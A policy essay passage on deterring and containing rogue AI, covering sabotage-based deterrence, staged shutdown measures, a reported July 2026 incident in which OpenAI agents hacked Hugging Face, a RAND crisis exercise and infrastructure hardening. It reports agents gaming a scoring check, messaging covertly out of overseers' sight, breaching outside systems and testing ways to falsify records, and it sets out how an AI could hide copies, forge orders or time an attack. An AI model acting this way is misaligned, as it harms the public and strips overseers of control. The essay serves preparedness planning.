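Countries competing to build advanced AI are in a more familiar position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that these countries already face Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project. Its rivals might begin by spying and secretly spoiling the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and bomb it if that failed. Burying the data centre would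 take years longer and cost far more, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

These threats are much more credible than a threat to black out one's own continent. A state can damage a rival's data centre without cutting off its own hospitals, and it can often find the target by satellite. Its rival can respond in the same way. Both sides could lose cities if the conflict grows, so both have reason to keep it limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres away from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They acknowledge that the arrangement depends on rational decision-makers.

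The threat of losing its own AI project may not deter a state that is behind in the race, because it might gladly accept that loss to destroy a better project. Mueller and two colleagues have compared this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. The leader would therefore have to threaten something the other state values more than its project.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a deeper objection. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

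(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where I is the upfront cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when π is 90 per cent, but 910 when π is 10 per cent. The threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting much more attractive. The paper argues that an AI race has no such protection, because the winner would dominate its rivals in every domain.

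Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let a country escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could hide weapons, use decoys or find other ways to deliver a bomb, and nobody could test a plan to defeat all these measures at once. His argument is persuasive for states, which can threaten each other's cities even if one has better AI. But he says he has no considered view on AIs that act as independent agents, so his work gives little reason to think a rogue AI could be deterred.

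The leading state might also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive lead in AI. It finds this very difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will dominate them, but more feasible if they are uncertain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* predicts that the difficulty of making such promises credible will contribute to a significant risk of war before any country develops superintelligence.

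If threats of sabotage slowed the race, they might stop a state from creating a rogue AI by accident. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that rivals might train their AIs to work against foreign populations, which could make dangerous goals more likely. The paper also accepts that deterrence could escalate into conflict, though it argues that an unrestrained race could too.

A rogue AI could try to exploit these threats. If it released a disease and planted evidence that a rival government was responsible, states might retaliate against each other while the AI remained hidden.

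## Stopping an AI before it spreads, and limiting the harm

People have little need to deter an AI that they can still switch off. An AI with roughly the abilities of skilled people would probably start out on machines whose owner could cut the power, and stopping it there would be easy. Stopping it gets harder as it spreads. If it starts at one site and the number of sites doubles every day, people would have to deal with 8 sites after three days and 512 after nine, and by then probably nobody would know where they all are.

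*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses by how much disruption they cause. The mildest affect at most a single data centre. More severe ones restrict computing, networks or robots across whole companies or countries. The last resort is an emergency shutdown of power and industry, which could endanger billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water. The paper also distinguishes *containment*, which stops the AI from acting freely, from *neutralisation*, which removes the threat. If people lift the restrictions before neutralising the AI, it can act freely again.

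### Four stages of spread

The times in this table are rough guesses, since nobody has ever had to do most of these things.

| Where the AI is | What would stop it | Who must act | How fast | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known data centre | Ending its programs, or cutting the site's network links and power | The operator | Minutes to hours | The services that run there |
| Several cloud providers | Closing many accounts and clusters at the same time | Competing companies, and governments in several countries | Hours to days | Online services across whole industries |
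| Unknown machines | Searching for copies while restricting networks | Nearly everyone who runs a network | Weeks or longer, perhaps without ever finishing | Much of what people do online, possibly region by region |
| In control of physical equipment | Cutting power to factories, robots and perhaps whole regions, by hand or by force | Utilities, armed forces and heads of government | Days, if it is still possible | Heating, water, medicine and food supplies |

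Staff at a single data centre would usually do best to cut the network links first, because this keeps copies of the AI from leaving and preserves evidence of what it did. This does less harm to people if staff can disconnect only the AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on resilience to AI accidents, warns that many companies may share one data centre, and that its design makes it hard to identify which tenant's AI is misbehaving. An operator that can't identify the tenant has to disconnect them all, perhaps including a hospital or a bank.

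Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable AI has started operating independently but has no backup sites yet. People would have to act on poor evidence during this period, which is reasonable because a mistake would be cheap. If closing a data centre for a day costs $20 million and an escape would do $100 billion of damage, closing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.02 per cent. For a regional blackout that costs $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent. (Both figures assume that the shutdown would work.)

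An AI probably wouldn't stay in two or three data centres for long. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI able to operate beyond a single site would usually spread to many, which would make it much harder to contain. Cloud companies would have to close its accounts at the same moment, because the first closure would alert the AI and give it time to move. If five companies each had an independent 90 per cent chance of acting within the hour, the chance of all five doing so would be only 59 per cent. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and websites for hiring freelancers, which would make it harder for the AI to rent computers and recruit helpers.

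Once copies of an AI are running on unknown machines, no single switch will stop them. Barnett and colleagues think tracking them down could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Some copies would probably be abroad, where a government could reach them only with the host country's cooperation or by violating its sovereignty.

Neutralising an AI would be even harder than containing it. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on ordinary devices and reassembles them when it infers from the news that people have relaxed. It would then return knowing how its first attempt had failed. Restarting computers in a restricted diagnostic mode might help. Replacing the equipment or leaving it disconnected indefinitely would be the surest remedies, but he doubts that people would accept either unless the damage was already close to existential.

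An AI that controls factories, robots or power stations can also defend them. Gruetzemacher would shut down power and industry only when people were about to lose control of their future, and only with very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He admits that such evidence may not arrive in time. He suggests that operators might need standing orders to shut everything down if they lose contact with their leaders. Such orders are risky because an AI could cause a blackout by cutting the telephone lines.

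His general rule is that a severe measure is justified once the AI's damage exceeds roughly the damage the measure itself would do. Officials who counted only the damage so far would act much too late, because by the time an AI had done as much harm as a national blackout would, a blackout might no longer stop it. Officials would therefore have to make an uncertain estimate of the damage still to come.

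### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

People can shut down a dangerous AI early and with little disruption only if somebody notices the problem in time. The most informative public case so far is from July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the trouble began during training in May, when agents that were supposed to be isolated started leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed an internal system in early July, the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board the agents were using or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff rebuilt the system and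 resumed testing. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but OpenAI had not neutralised the behaviour that produced them, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
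| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days from the break-in, and 69 days from the first message, to discover who was responsible. An AI that started at one site and doubled its sites daily would have reached 512 in those nine days. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

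*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents findings from six days at OpenAI. The three investigators were working for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, together with Redwood Research, which studies how to control it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack.

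The agents were trying to pass a difficult hacking test. They had already found a way to cheat but thought a check in the scoring program might detect it. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI says the version of the program it used didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The outside investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although the agents had tested ways to falsify records of their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators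 to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check OpenAI's own report, so the explanation of why detection took so long comes mainly from OpenAI.

The incident is weak evidence of what a dispersed, hostile AI could do. These agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing suggests that they were trying to survive a shutdown or gain power over people. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual safeguards for the tests. The agents still depended on OpenAI to run, so it could stop them by ending the tests, and it then locked away the main model involved. Nobody had to hunt for copies around the world or cut off a city's electricity, and OpenAI says its customers lost no service.

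The incident is better evidence about detection, and there it is worrying. The agents left tens of thousands of messages and files and crashed a system, yet it took weeks for anyone to understand what they were doing. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that the agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear.

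### Who is responsible?

OpenAI and Hugging Face could simply share what they knew, but governments under attack might suspect each other instead. Smith and colleagues explored this problem in their Robot Insurgency exercise, which they ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

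In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents haven't communicated with anyone or revealed their goals.

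In the first turn, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's immediate help to lock down networks, which it could hardly request while mobilising against China. If officials thought there was a 40 per cent chance that China was responsible, and a 30 per cent chance each for terrorists and an AI, acting on the most likely explanation would still carry a 60 per cent chance of being wrong.

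Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is useful because governments could take some of the most urgent steps before identifying the attacker.

In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the runs, participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

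Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. Their pessimism comes partly from the scenario, which gave nobody a chance to stop the AI while it was still in one data centre. In the second turn, the organisers also told participants who the culprit was, so the exercise can't show how long a real investigation would take.

### Preparations and their weaknesses

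Governments could start by passing a law that settles who can order a data centre to be shut down. Jackson points out that firefighters may clearly cut the power to a burning building, but cutting off a data centre because somebody suspects its AI of disrupting local infrastructure would be far more complicated. Without agreed rules, officials could spend the critical hours negotiating with the owner, its tenants and the electricity company. Regular drills could check that the network links disconnect and the backup generators stop. Officials would also need to work out what to shut down, and Jackson warns that doing this quickly enough could be impossible without preparation.

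Some shutdowns could be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse, and nuclear reactors shut down when measurements leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher recommends similar automatic shutdowns, or circuit breakers, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Against an AI that is resisting, he recommends deliberate, step-by-step escalation. He thinks a circuit breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. This is sensible for an AI data centre, but if a hospital depended on the same systems, an attacker could harm its patients by making the circuit breaker fail.

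Officials would also need records of where large computing clusters are. In their 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues judged that governments already had the technology to track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres, but that secure chips that report their own location were far from ready. They urged governments to start international tracking soon, because delay would make it harder. The main weakness of such records is that they cover where the chips are but not what they are running. They would also leave out most of the personal computers that a dispersed AI might use.

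Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres away from cities, which would make a physical attack less dangerous to civilians. A separate grid connection would let the electricity company disconnect a data centre without blacking out its neighbours. But a remote site with its own power station might keep running after the company disconnected it, so separating the supply could make the AI harder to stop.

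Gruetzemacher suggests that all large power supplies should have a shutdown control that people operate physically and hackers can't override. At least two people on site would have to approve a restart. If an AI had an independent 20 per cent chance of deceiving each of two people, it would deceive both only 4 per cent of the time. The protection would be much weaker if one convincing forged order could fool them both.

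Engineers would have to prepare networks to be divided before anyone could clear the AI from one region at a time. This is difficult because services in one region may depend on computers in another, where a clinic may keep its records, for example. Operators could find many of these hidden links by briefly disconnecting a region on a quiet night. But dividing the network would do little to contain an AI that had already reached every region.

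Lohn recommends manual fallbacks as a defense against hackers, and they would also reduce the harm from almost any shutdown. People would need hand-operated pumps and valves and a way to run local power supplies without the usual software. Hospitals would need paper records and their own power. Jackson recommends keeping such methods even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Their main weakness is staffing. If automation let a water company cut its workforce from 100 to 20, the company might keep its hand-operated valves but lose most of the people who knew how to use them.

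People would also need food. Gruetzemacher thinks food may be the easiest place to begin, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their findings.

Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted governments to arrange a private channel to China before a crisis. Officials on both sides could then learn about the danger and agree on how to verify an attack. The channel's main weakness is trust, because an AI might forge messages and a rival government might treat a genuine warning as a trick. Regular contact between people who know each other would help, but it wouldn't persuade a government that saw an advantage in letting its rival suffer.

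### Is hardening worthwhile?

Jackson argues for resilience even if no AI goes rogue. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of *normal accidents*. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices people install. Jackson expects this to happen as companies add AI agents to power grids, supply chains and other already complicated systems. Manual fallbacks would help in these accidents too, and they would work before anyone knew who was responsible, a major advantage given that the RAND participants struggled with that question.

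His argument supports the investment, but he deliberately sets aside the most extreme scenarios. A town that can cope for two days while engineers fix a faulty program might not cope with an opponent that attacks its water, power and hospitals at the same time and adapts to every repair. Companies may also spend too little on protection, because a careless supplier can still bring down a firm that has protected itself. Governments would probably have to require some protections or pay for them.

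Gruetzemacher adds that hardening would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. If they know that people have food, water and working hospitals, they can act on weaker evidence, and so act sooner. He thinks hardening might also deter an AI by making the threat to switch it off more credible.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient so that the race to advanced AI is less likely to cause a war. But that resilience would also help a rogue AI running in the industry's data centres, so whoever builds them would need to include a reliable way for people to shut the data centres down.

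### An AI that waits

A deceptive AI could defeat many of these preparations by waiting. As in the takeover Shulman describes, it might never need to escape, and people would not discover that shutdown no longer worked until they tried it. Cotra similarly fears that hidden agents inside an AI company could corrupt the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within about six months, though this is her forecast, not a finding of the investigation.

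Shutting down an AI can become more damaging over time, even if the AI isn't hiding anything. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of control in which people come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it. Closing a data centre might cost $20 million today, but in ten years it might endanger thousands of patients because hospitals had moved their essential work there. Maintaining manual fallbacks would limit the harm from a shutdown.

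Waiting is risky for the AI too. Suppose that each year developers have a 10 per cent chance of replacing it or discovering its aims. It then has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years. If an attack would have a 30 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance in five years, waiting gives the AI a 53 per cent chance overall, so it does better to wait. If hardening cut the 90 per cent to 45 per cent, waiting would give it only a 27 per cent chance, and it would do better to attack now.

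Hardening might bring an attack forward, but people should probably prefer an early attack to a later one, because the AI would control less and they would still know how to live without it. Hardening should also lower the chance that an immediate attack succeeds. The danger is greatest while the work is half finished, when the AI can see that its chances are getting worse but the defences aren't ready.

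Protections that don't require anyone to detect the AI's intentions should work best against a patient AI. For example, Gruetzemacher proposes that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment under human control, with the check built into their hardware. If each permission lasted a day, people could stop the robots within a day by withholding the next one, no matter how long the AI had been planning. This would fail if the AI deceived the people who issued the permissions, or if it ran the factory and left the check out of new robots. It could also fail if, after ten years without an incident, a government looking for savings stopped paying for the inspectors who make sure the check is still there.
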